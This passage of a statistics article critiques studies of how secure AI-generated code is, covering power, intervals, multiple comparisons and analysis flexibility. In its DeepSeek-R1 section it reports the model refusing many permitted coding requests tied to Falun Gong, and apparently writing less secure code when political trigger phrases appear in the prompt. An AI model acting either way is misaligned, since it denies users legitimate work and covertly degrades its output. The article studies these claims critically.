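A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true rates are the ones Cankurt measured, an unpaired comparison needs about 280 tasks per model to reach that power, according to the sample-size formula applied earlier to flag rates. With 89 tasks, the power is about 35%, so the study would miss a true 10-point gap roughly two times out of three.

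Low power also distorts significant results. With 89 unpaired tasks, the observed gap has to be about 12.5 points for p to fall below 0.05. If the true gap is 10 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore too large. Someone who reads only the significant comparisons will overestimate how much models differ.

For a paired study, the number of tasks is about

*n* = 7.85 × (share of tasks where the models disagree) / (difference in rates)²

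Detecting a 10-point gap like Cankurt's would take about 285 tasks if the two models disagreed on 37% of them, as expected if their failures were independent. It would take about 200 tasks if they disagreed on 26%, and 150 if they disagreed on 19%. Pairing can nearly halve the number of tasks required, but only if the models tend to fail on the same ones. A team can estimate the disagreement rate from a small pilot before deciding how many tasks to write.

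### Intervals for small counts

The ordinary formula for a confidence interval is also less reliable for small subgroups. Cankurt writes that GPT-5.2 did "dramatically better" in Python, where 5 of 44 programs were vulnerable (11.4%), than in JavaScript, where 12 of 45 were (26.7%). For the Python rate, the formula gives a 95% interval of 2% to 21%, but it calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. When the number of vulnerable programs is small, the observed rate is often too low, and then so is the standard error.

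The Wilson interval avoids this by asking, for each possible true rate, whether the observed count would be surprising. It keeps the rates for which the count would not be. For an observed rate *p* among *n* independent programs, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 5 of 44 programs it runs from 5% to 24%.

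A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the experiment, and updates it with the data. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, and *v* of *n* programs are vulnerable, the updated plausibility follows a Beta(*v* + 1, *n* − *v* + 1) distribution. For 5 of 44, the middle 95% of this distribution is also about 5% to 24%. Given the prior, there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies in this interval. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. Anyone who uses a Bayesian interval has to justify the prior. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, who warned against the ordinary formulas for small tests, recommend both Bayesian and non-Bayesian replacements.

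Combining the Wilson intervals for the two languages gives an interval of −1 to 31 percentage points for the gap. GPT-5.2 may well write safer Python than JavaScript, but the interval includes zero, so 89 programs are too few to establish a difference.

In the extreme case, where none of 12 programs is vulnerable, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 24%, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior has almost the same upper limit.

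### The Copilot replication

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) used a newer version of Copilot to rerun the 29 Python tasks from the main experiment by Pearce and colleagues, and reported that the share of vulnerable programs had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. Other papers repeat these figures, including *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

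The starting figure is wrong. Pearce and colleagues found 219 vulnerable programs out of 571 in Python, or 38.4%. The replication's table copies their counts correctly for 28 tasks, but for one task about hard-coded passwords (798-2) it prints 1 vulnerable program of 22 instead of 11 of 21. The printed numbers are the same as those in the row above, so this was probably a copying slip. It made the improvement look smaller than it was, since the correct fall is 11.1 points. (The introduction to the replication gives yet another pair of figures, 35.35% and 25.06%. The latter is what the 112 vulnerable programs come to if the total is 447, a number that appears in the paper's discussion, instead of the 411 in its table.)

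The strength of the evidence depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | 2021 | 2023 | Fall | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programs treated as independent | 38.4% | 27.3% | 11.1 points | 5 to 17 | 0.0002 |
| Programs clustered by task | 38.4% | 27.3% | 11.1 | −5 to 27 | 0.16 |
| Every task weighted equally | 41.3% | 20.9% | 20.4 | 6 to 35 | 0.008 |
| Copilot's first suggestion only | 37.9% | 17.2% | 20.7 | −1 to 43 | 0.15 |

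The first row does not account for the similarity between programs written for the same task. The second row does, and it also makes use of the fact that both studies had the same tasks.

The third row shows a paired comparison for studies with several programs per task. The estimate is the average of the 29 differences between each task's rates in the two years, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √29. The fall nearly doubles because this method gives every task equal weight. In 2023 the number of usable programs ranged from 1 to 32 per task, and the tasks with high vulnerability rates happened to have many. Three of those tasks supplied 20% of the programs and 49% of the vulnerable ones in 2023, but only about 9% of the programs in 2021.

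Weighting tasks equally seems better here, because the number of distinct suggestions Copilot offered for a task doesn't indicate the task's importance. The drawback is that a task with very few programs counts as much as a task with many. One task about revealing sensitive information went from 6 vulnerable programs of 25 to 0 of 1, and that single program counts as much as the 32 for another task, although the 95% Wilson interval for 0 of 1 runs from 0% to 79%. Trying both weightings and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false positive rate, so the choice belongs in the analysis plan, before anyone sees the results.

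The last row uses one program per task, so McNemar's test suits it. Copilot's first suggestion was vulnerable in 11 of the 29 tasks in 2021 and in 5 in 2023. It was vulnerable in both years for two tasks, only in 2021 for nine and only in 2023 for three. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 12 changes would split nine to three or more unevenly about 15% of the time. Pairing the results by task did not make the test more sensitive, because an overlap of about two tasks would be expected by chance.

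### What else changed between the two studies

Suppose the fall is real, in the sense that another set of similar tasks would show it too. It could still come from the measurement instead of from Copilot, because much else was different:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Technical preview | Version 1.77.9225 |
| CodeQL | Version 2.5.7 | Version 2.12.4 |
| Rules for hard-coded credentials and for unpacking archives | Custom | Replacements, as the custom rules no longer ran |
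| Suggestions per task | 25 requested | Up to 55, collected over several rounds |
| Programs removed as duplicates | Same sequence of tokens | Same structure, even if names and comments differed |
| Hand review of four weaknesses | By the original team | By the replication's team |

The replaced rules affect four tasks: three about hard-coded credentials and one about unpacking an archive safely. Vulnerable programs on those four tasks fell from 30 of 72 to 0 of 53. Majdinasab and colleagues name the change of CodeQL version and rules as one reason.

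The hand review may matter even more. Three tasks involve storing passwords, and the original team had counted weak hashing methods such as MD5 as a flaw. The 2023 reviewers ignored the strength of the hashing algorithm because they considered it irrelevant to the weakness. Vulnerable programs on these tasks fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46.

Leaving out the affected tasks shows how much of the result depends on them:

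| Tasks included | All programs pooled | Every task weighted equally | p-value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 38.4% to 27.3% | 41.3% to 20.9% | 0.008 |
| Without the four with replaced rules | 37.9% to 31.3% | 39.6% to 24.2% | 0.04 |
| Also without the three on password storage | 34.0% to 34.9% | 36.0% to 26.9% | 0.19 |

With all seven tasks removed, the pooled rate doesn't fall at all. This doesn't prove that Copilot didn't improve, because removing the tasks discards any real progress on them along with the effect of the changed standard. Some of the improvement on those tasks is probably genuine, since GitHub announced a filter against insecure patterns, including hard-coded credentials, in February 2023. The replication also found better hashing in Copilot's top suggestions for password storage.

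Pearce and colleagues published their programs, so someone could separate the two by running the new rules on the old programs and having one set of reviewers label both years' programs without knowing which year each came from. The same check would help with any claim about a trend, including Veracode's claim that pass rates have stayed flat.

### A human baseline chosen for its mistakes

Some researchers compare a model with people instead of with another model. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, started from 153 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability that somebody later fixed. They deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, and let Copilot continue. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in 51 cases (33%), the fix in 39 (25%), and neither in the remaining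 63. They concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities.

The human error rate in this comparison is 100% because the study included only cases where a human had made the mistake. Any other programmer, or the same one on another attempt, would also have had an error rate below 100%. If the researchers had instead collected 153 cases where Copilot had written a vulnerability and asked people to complete the same code, people would have looked better than Copilot for the same reason.

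The 33% is also a lower limit, because Asare and colleagues did not determine whether the 63 unmatched suggestions were safe and did not look for new flaws in any of the 153. If all 63 were vulnerable, the rate would be 75%. Copilot may also have seen some of these projects, in their faulty or repaired versions, during training. The experiment does show that Copilot doesn't repeat every human mistake, but to learn whether it makes fewer mistakes than people do, the researchers would have needed a new group of programmers to complete the same 153 files.

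### Two user studies of people with an assistant

Randomized experiments solve the baseline problem by assigning programmers to work with or without an assistant. The two best-known experiments, both from 2022, used models from OpenAI's Codex family and are often cited as contradicting each other.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, assigned 33 participants, mostly students, to work with an assistant and 14 to work without. Everyone tried the same five short tasks. These are the shares of participants whose answers were secure, whether or not the code worked:

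| Task | With the assistant (33 people) | Without (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only in one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

Perry and colleagues write in their abstract that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". Their combined regression over all five tasks, which adjusts for experience and training, gives less clear evidence. The odds of a secure answer with the assistant were 0.53 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.28 to 1.02, p = 0.056). Perry and colleagues describe no adjustment for having five answers from each person, and if one person's answers resemble each other, the interval should be wider. In the single-task regressions, the difference between the groups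 is never significant at the paper's own threshold for multiple testing.

With 14 people in the control group, each person accounts for 7 percentage points. On the encryption task, the 22-point gap has an interval from about −5 to 48. For the database task, the paper's text reports SQL injection flaws in 36% of answers with the assistant and 7% without, with a p-value of 0.041. But the table gives 21% for the control group, and only that figure is consistent with the 64% of the control group whose code worked. Counting three control group answers as flawed instead of one would raise the p-value to about 0.3.

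In the other study, *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), 58 students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Half had an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Three of the researchers reviewed the submissions together, without knowing who had used the assistant, and recorded every flaw they found.

Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are no worse than some tolerable limit. Its null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by more than a chosen margin, whereas an ordinary test's null hypothesis is that the two groups are equal. The margin here was 10%, so the hypothesis to reject was that students with the assistant wrote more than 1.1 times as many severe flaws per line as students without it. The researchers could reject it for functions that compiled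 (p = 0.04), but not for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05).

The students with the assistant had fewer severe flaws per line, but they wrote more lines (281 on average, against 248) and had slightly more of these flaws per compiled function (2.21 against 2.09). The published non-inferiority results cover only flaws per line. The test is one-sided, and its p-value of 0.04 means that an ordinary two-sided 95% interval would extend past the 10% limit. An increase of several percent remains possible, so the abstract's statement that the models do "not introduce new security risks" is too strong.

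Later authors have mistaken the margin for a finding. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* states that the assistant "causes only 10% more security bugs". The 10% is a limit the researchers chose, not an increase they measured, and they noted that the software industry has no agreed value for such a limit.

The studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Four of Perry and colleagues' five tasks were in Python or JavaScript and involved cryptography, file paths or databases. The students in the other study wrote only C, where most of the flaws were memory errors. Perry and colleagues also found no large difference on their one C task. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) also found that the effect depends on the task, with no major difference on an easier problem and better security with Copilot on a harder one. Both studies could be right if an assistant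 makes some kinds of code less secure and leaves others unchanged. Perry and colleagues' interval is also consistent with no effect, so the two results would be compatible even if the tasks had been alike.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Recent experiments with newer assistants have often ended without a significant result. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 freelance developers to build part of a small web application with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. They scored the 138 working solutions on five security points. The abstract reports no significant differences between the groups.

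After adjustment for experience and other factors, developers passed an estimated 36% of the security points without AI, 42% with free Gemini and 46% with paid Gemini. The odds of passing a point were 1.54 times as high with paid Gemini as with no AI (95% interval 1.06 to 2.25). On its own, that comparison is significant, with a p-value of 0.025. Jost and colleagues corrected for comparing three pairs of groups, which raised the p-value to 0.065. The same correction would widen the interval to roughly 0.98 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with no benefit but also with more than doubled odds. The best estimate is a moderate benefit, and reporting only "no significant difference" would omit both that estimate and the range around it.

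If all 159 solutions had been usable, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a conventionally medium-sized effect. The differences it found were smaller than that, and Jost and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such effects. The total score also combines flaws that followed different patterns. Passwords were badly stored in 40% of the solutions written without AI, compared with 17% and 20% in the Gemini groups, while more than 90% of the solutions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, which tricks a user's browser into sending unwanted commands.

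A difference can also fail to reach significance because scores are already at the bottom or top of the scale. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers each do one Java task with Copilot and a different one without. No solution was fully secure in either condition. On the task of opening an encrypted connection, the count was 0 of 22 both with and without Copilot. The true rate in each condition could still be as high as 15%, and the count of fully secure solutions would not change if an assistant removed two of a solution's three flaws.

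That experiment was also less precise than it could have been. Each developer worked both with and without Copilot, so the developers could have served as their own controls if the analysis had adjusted for the difference between the tasks. Mousavi and colleagues instead analysed each task separately, comparing 22 developers with 22 others.

To show that two models are about equally secure, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. They choose it before the experiment, for a reason they can state. A company might decide, for example, that a difference of less than 5 points would not justify changing its coding assistant. The usual equivalence test is a pair of one-sided tests, one against each limit. In this example, it amounts to calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking whether all of it lies between −5 and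 5 points. An interval inside the margin supports equivalence. If it also excludes zero, it shows a real but negligible difference. An interval that extends beyond the margin leaves the question open, unless it shows a clear win for one model.

Most published comparisons leave open whether the models differ, even when their scores are the same. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick each produced 26 vulnerable programs in Cankurt's test. Without pairing the results by task, the 90% interval for the difference between any two of them is ±11 points. If two of the models had different results on 20 tasks, with each doing better on ten, pairing would narrow the interval to ±8 points. Both intervals are too wide to show that the models are within 5 points of each other.

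Showing equivalence takes more data than most studies of AI code have collected. If two models both write vulnerable code 30% of the time, a study needs about 1,440 independent programs from each to have an 80% chance of confirming that their rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. For a margin of 10 points, it needs about 360 from each. As before, pairing reduces these numbers more when the models tend to fail on the same tasks.

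## Many comparisons and flexible analysis

The gap between GPT-5.2 and the last-placed models in the six-model test is one of many possible comparisons in the same data. Six models form 15 pairs. Cankurt also sorted the results into two languages and ten OWASP categories, and used three analyzers for Python and four for JavaScript, five different analyzers in total. Comparing every pair of models in every category, with each analyzer in each language it covers, would take 15 × 10 × 7 = 1,050 tests. If all six models were equally secure, a threshold of p < 0.05 could still produce about 50 significant differences.

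Anyone who looks through such results for a striking contrast is choosing from about 1,050 possible comparisons, even though nobody tested them all. For example, GPT-5.2 had four findings of server-side request forgery, and the other models had five or six each. Cankurt suggests that GPT-5.2's training data contains better examples of how to check web addresses. But with 60 combinations of model and category, chance is enough to explain a difference of one or two findings.

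### Two error rates and two procedures

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set (or "family") of tests. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, it is 1 − 0.95^*m* for *m* tests at the 5% level, which gives 23% for 5 tests, 54% for 15 and 99.8% for 120. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among a study's statistically significant results.

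The simplest way to control the family-wise rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. Suppose that a team tests six security prompts against no prompt and gets these p-values (the numbers are invented):

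| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five prompts have a significant effect. Bonferroni keeps only the first.

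Holm's limits are 0.05/6, 0.05/5, 0.05/4 and so on. The team compares the p-values with these limits in order, starting with the smallest, and stops at the first one above its limit. The first two pass and the third fails, so the results for two prompts remain significant under Holm's method.

The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.05 × rank/6. The team works up from the bottom of the list until it reaches a p-value within its limit, which happens at the fourth prompt. That prompt and the three above it count as discoveries, including the third, even though its p-value of 0.027 is above its own limit of 0.025.

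Holm's method suits a short list of consequential claims, such as "this prompt makes code safer", because a single false claim could lead someone to adopt a useless prompt. Benjamini-Hochberg suits screening, where a team tests a hundred phrases to find a few worth retesting and can tolerate some false leads. Its guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, whereas Holm's holds however the tests are related.

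Both procedures depend on which tests are grouped into one family. Lunghi and colleagues compared six methods with an unguided baseline on three models and three benchmarks, and applied Holm separately to each combination of model and benchmark. On their independent measure of working, secure code, that makes nine families of six tests. Ten of the 54 differences were significant, and in seven of those the method did worse than the baseline. If no method had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive across nine independent families could still be as high as 37%. With all 54 tests in one family, the gain of 11.9 points for Steering, one of their own methods, would no longer be significant. Separate families are reasonable for a reader who has one model and one kind of task, but a single family is more suitable for the claim that a method helped somewhere.

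### How far apart six equal models would finish

A ranking always has a first and a last place, even if the models are identical. Across all six models, 25.1% of Cankurt's programs were vulnerable. If that were every model's true rate, the standard error of one model's result on 89 independent tasks would be √(0.251 × 0.749/89), or 4.6 percentage points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of six independent, normally distributed results is 2.53 standard errors, or about 11.6 points. The observed gap was 10.1 points, slightly less than the average gap for equal models.

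That calculation treats the models' results as unrelated, but all six answered the same tasks, which makes their rates more alike. If *r* is the correlation between two models' results on the same task, the expected gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*):

| Correlation between models | Expected gap if all six are equal | Chance of a gap of at least 10.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 points | About 70% |
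| 0.25 | 10.1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 5.8 | 4% |

The agreement among the five models that Peng, Wang and Zhu tested implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. If Cankurt's models were similarly correlated, equally secure models would differ by 6.5 to 8 points on average, and a gap of 10.1 points or more would occur between 10% and 30% of the time. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the choice among these six models matters. Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models, would be better because it uses the actual overlap in Cankurt's data instead of a guessed correlation.

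### The largest of six language gaps

Of the programs GPT-5.2 wrote, 5 of 44 in Python and 12 of 45 in JavaScript were vulnerable, a gap of 15.3 percentage points. Tested alone, this gap has a p-value of 0.10 by Fisher's exact test, or 0.07 by the less conservative chi-squared test. But it is the largest of six such gaps. If no model had a real gap and the six tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be this low or lower between a third and a half of the time.

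Among the other five models, JavaScript was worse than Python by 8.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for Llama 4 Maverick, 3.8 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.7 for Grok 4, and better by 5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. The six gaps, including GPT-5.2's, average 5.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.0. If all six models had the same true gap, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 9 points on independent tasks, and less on shared ones. There is therefore little reason to think that GPT-5.2 has a special strength in Python, or that its training data leans towards Python, as Cankurt suggests.

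### Choices made after seeing the results

Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg correct only for the tests that researchers count, not for analyses they considered and dropped or would have run if the data had looked different. A team might choose among three severity thresholds, two sets of analyzer rules, two ways to handle a troublesome task and two denominators, which makes 24 possible analyses of one comparison. Even honest researchers may find the analysis that gives a clear result the most sensible one.

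The effect on a ranking can be large. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven coding tools the same 81 Python tasks. They looked for six weaknesses with CodeQL and six with GPT-4o, and counted 995 findings. IBM's watsonx had the second-fewest findings but the most critical ones. Their published counts allow several other rankings:

| What counts | watsonx | The other six tools | watsonx's place (1 = fewest) |
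|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 120 | 98–173 | 2 |
| High-severity findings only | 57 | 61–128 | 1 |
| Critical findings only | 61 | 36–56 | 7 |
| All except CWE-200 | 103 | 63–95 | 7 |
| CodeQL's findings only | 51 | 45–105 | 2 |
| GPT-4o's findings only | 69 | 53–68 | 7 |

CWE-200 is the exposure of sensitive information, and 69% of CWE-200 findings were web applications with debug mode switched on. An analyst could reasonably exclude them because debug mode is meant for testing, or include them because programmers forget to switch it off. That choice alone moves watsonx from second place to last.

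The same table can show which results don't depend on such choices. Amazon's CodeWhisperer had the fewest findings in five of the six rows and the second-fewest in the other. The claim that CodeWhisperer did well on these tasks survives every choice in the table, while any claim about watsonx needs the choice stated beside it. (These counts say nothing about chance, and the paper reports no significance tests.)

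Researchers can publish such a table themselves. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, tested whether describing an industry, such as healthcare or nuclear power, changes the security of the code. Six models wrote Python programs for nine tasks, one per weakness, with a neutral prompt or a prompt set in one of eight industries. Semgrep and Bandit flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of the industry ones. Most of the rows below come from the paper. The last is calculated from its rates for each task:

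| Analysis | Change with industry prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All programs pooled | −2.7 points | 0.24 |
| Only programs that both analyzers flag | −1.1 points | 0.56 |
| Without the deserialization and path traversal tasks | +0.4 points | 1.00 |
| Labels shuffled within each task | Fewer flags | 0.044 |
| Regression with a term for each task | Odds × 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Every task counted as one observation | −2.5 points | 0.25 |

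A team that wanted a finding could have published either of the two significant rows alone. Both rows test whether the flag rate changed on these nine tasks, which is narrower than what the other rows test. Six of the tasks never produced a flag, so the effect comes from the other three. The last row tests whether the change would extend to new tasks, and nine tasks are too few to tell.

Even on the nine tasks, the industry setting may not be the cause, because the industry prompts often also changed the request. For example, the deserialization task required one file format in its neutral version and several in its industry version. A third set of prompts kept each task intact and swapped only the terms. Its flag rate was 13.2%, which did not differ significantly from the rate for the neutral prompts (p = 0.76).

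The industries hardly differed. The lowest of the eight p-values was 0.12, or 0.96 after Bonferroni correction. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran call this a "substantive null, not merely low power", but by their own calculation the test could reliably detect a change only if it was at least about 9 percentage points, from a baseline of 14%.

A team can limit flexible analysis by preregistering its study. Before generating any code, it publishes a dated plan that fixes the tasks, the detector and its rules, the severity threshold, the reasons for excluding a program, the main comparison and the correction for multiple comparisons. Any analysis in the final paper that wasn't in the plan then counts as exploratory. If the team later finds a problem it didn't anticipate, such as a broken task, it can still change the plan, as long as it reports the change and the result under the original plan.

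Researchers can often check an exploratory finding with a new test. Generating all 534 of Cankurt's programs cost less than $10. Writing new tasks and reviewing the findings takes far more work, but a team can set aside half of its tasks at the start, search the other half for patterns, and test those patterns on the tasks it set aside.

### Political trigger words and DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, writes less secure code when the prompt mentions subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in ten security categories. The researchers added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "run by the Falun Gong" (a spiritual movement banned in China) to the model's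 general instructions. They ran every task five times with each of 121 configurations of phrases, including one with no added phrase, which gave 250 responses per configuration and 30,250 per model.

A language model graded each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Without added phrases, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses were vulnerable. With "an industrial control system based in Tibet" added, 27.2% were, the highest rate in the post. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which the company rounds to "almost 50%".

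CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow party values may have given these words negative associations. It also states that the words make the code less secure on average, but not insecure every time.

The Tibet result is weak evidence on its own. With 250 independent responses on each side, the 8.2-point difference has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is one of 120 possible comparisons with the baseline. If all 121 configurations had a true rate of 19%, the highest observed rate would average about 25.5% and would reach 27.2% about 11% of the time. All configurations shared tasks, so pairing the responses by task might give stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike has not published the rates this would require.

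The company also reports that several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically significant effects. It gives no p-values and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. At the 5% level, 120 comparisons would produce about six significant results by chance. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking, because the company's post gives the rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings.

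The choice of baseline also matters. CrowdStrike had given some results to the Washington Post two months earlier, and according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8% of the code for industrial control systems was flawed when the prompt mentioned no sensitive group. If that figure comes from the same experiment, about half of the 8.2-point rise comes from mentioning the industrial control system and the rest from mentioning Tibet. The difference due to Tibet would then be 57 vulnerable responses out of 250 without the mention and 68 out of 250 with it, which gives a p-value of about 0.26.

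The September results included a much larger effect, with 42.1% of the code flawed when the control system was for the Islamic State. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for that group. If about 100 responses remained after refusals, the p-value is about 0.0004, or roughly 0.05 after Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons. But many models may be reluctant to help a terrorist group, so this result is weak evidence of an effect specific to Chinese politics.

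The refusals are the stronger evidence of political bias. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. This difference is too large to be due to chance, and measuring it doesn't require judging whether code is secure. But the refusals make the vulnerability rates harder to compare, because the code DeepSeek-R1 did write may come from a different mix of tasks.

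Errors by the judge could also contribute. One person graded 85 responses to check the judge, which was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. The check covered fewer than one response per configuration, so it can't show whether the judge was stricter with some phrases than with others. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge was given the phrases, which might also have appeared in names and comments in the code.

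The list of phrases also contains few neutral equivalents, such as a region or religious group that is not sensitive in China. Any added phrase might change the code a little, so these would serve as controls. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used such a control in their study of industries, adding prompts about online shopping and education to see whether critical infrastructure had an effect of its own. The flag rate for the added prompts was 10.5%, close to the 11.4% for critical infrastructure.

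CrowdStrike probably has the data for a much better test. The published list contains 13 named organisations, 12 other settings (including no setting) and 9 political options (including none). If each organisation was used alone and each other setting was combined with every political option, there would be 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 configurations, which is the number tested. Each political phrase would then have appeared in 12 settings and 3,000 responses. CrowdStrike could compare all responses that mention Tibet with all those that mention no place or group, and do the same for each of the other phrases. This would take eight tests instead of 120, and could detect a difference of about 3 points on these tasks.

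A public attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result failed, but it doesn't refute the result. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* (gersonkroiz) describes trying several versions of the tasks, the political phrases and the judge's instructions. In the main experiment, the judge rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without political phrases, so a 43% rise was impossible. The report also notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replicators have no background in security. Without political phrases, the same model's rate was 19% in CrowdStrike's study and 85% in the replication, which shows how much the rate depends on the tasks and the judge.

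Other tests provide only indirect evidence. *SecDrift* included DeepSeek-R1 and found no effect of industry, but the model returned code for only 43% of the prompts, and only six of its programs were flagged. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code for an American defence contractor. That result involves a different model and trigger, and according to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients in CrowdStrike's tests. CrowdStrike's data may contain a real effect, but the published figures are not enough to establish its size or cause.

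### The case against correction

Correcting for many comparisons makes real differences harder to find. With a Bonferroni correction for all 15 pairs of models, the power of an unpaired comparison in Cankurt's test falls from about 35% to about 9%. Reaching 80% power with the correction would take about 510 tasks per model, instead of 280 without it.

Some statisticians object on principle to correcting for multiple comparisons. Two different models almost never have exactly the same true rate, so these procedures may guard against an error that hardly ever occurs, finding a difference where none exists. The definition of a family of comparisons is partly arbitrary, and nobody corrects for the comparisons in other people's papers. Correction can also penalize openness, because a company that publishes all 120 comparisons faces a threshold of 0.0004, while one that publishes only the best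 of them appears to face 0.05.

These are good reasons not to correct automatically, especially when a study has one main comparison chosen in advance. They don't justify picking the largest of many differences and reporting it as if it were the only one. Even if every model differs slightly from every other, the largest observed gap is usually bigger than the true gap between those two models.

A multilevel model addresses that exaggeration directly. It treats the models' true rates as values from a common distribution, estimates how widely they vary, and pulls each observed rate toward the average:

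adjusted rate = average + *B* × (observed rate − average)

where *B* = (true variance between models) / (true variance + chance variance). If the observed rates vary no more than chance would produce, *B* is near 0 and every model gets almost the average rate. With so much data that chance hardly matters, *B* is near 1 and the rates barely change.

In Cankurt's test, the six rates have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Chance alone would produce the same spread on independent tasks, so *B* is about 0.02 and all six adjusted rates are about 25%. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5 on shared tasks, chance accounts for only half of the variance and *B* is about 0.5. GPT-5.2's rate then rises from 19.1% to 22.0%, and the rate of the three models in last place falls from 29.2% to 27.2%. The gap shrinks from 10.1 points to about 5, which is a better estimate of the gap on a new set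 of tasks.

Six models are too few to estimate the true variance well, so *B* is uncertain. The method also assumes that no model is known in advance to be different. The estimate for a model trained specifically for security would be pulled too far toward the others unless the analysis allowed for that difference. A multilevel model can't correct for a biased detector or for an analysis chosen after seeing the data.

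The method is most useful when a study has many small groups with a common structure, as CrowdStrike's does. An analysis could estimate one effect for each setting, one for each political phrase and one for each task, with a smaller adjustment for each combination. The estimate for an industrial control system in Tibet would also draw on the responses for Tibet in other settings and for control systems elsewhere, instead of relying only on 250 responses chosen because their rate was high.

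## Minimum standards for a credible security claim

Published advice on testing language models comes from security researchers, software engineers and statisticians. A team that follows only one group's advice can still publish a misleading number, because the security researchers say little about chance error and the statisticians say little about programs that don't work.

### What existing guidance covers

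The most relevant advice is in *Position*, a short position paper by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026). It examined five methods for making models write safer code and found that their developers had tested them in incompatible ways. For example, SVEN's developers used 60 tasks and CodeQL, while PromSec's used Bandit and another analyzer on their own datasets, so a security rate of 80% means something different for each. *Position* recommends testing security and function together, combining several detectors, checking model judges, reporting empty outputs and trying hostile prompts. It does not mention sample sizes, confidence intervals or significance tests. It shows that wording matters by reporting that SafeCoder's security rate fell from 89.0% to 86.3% with a reworded prompt, but does not estimate how much the rate would vary by chance.

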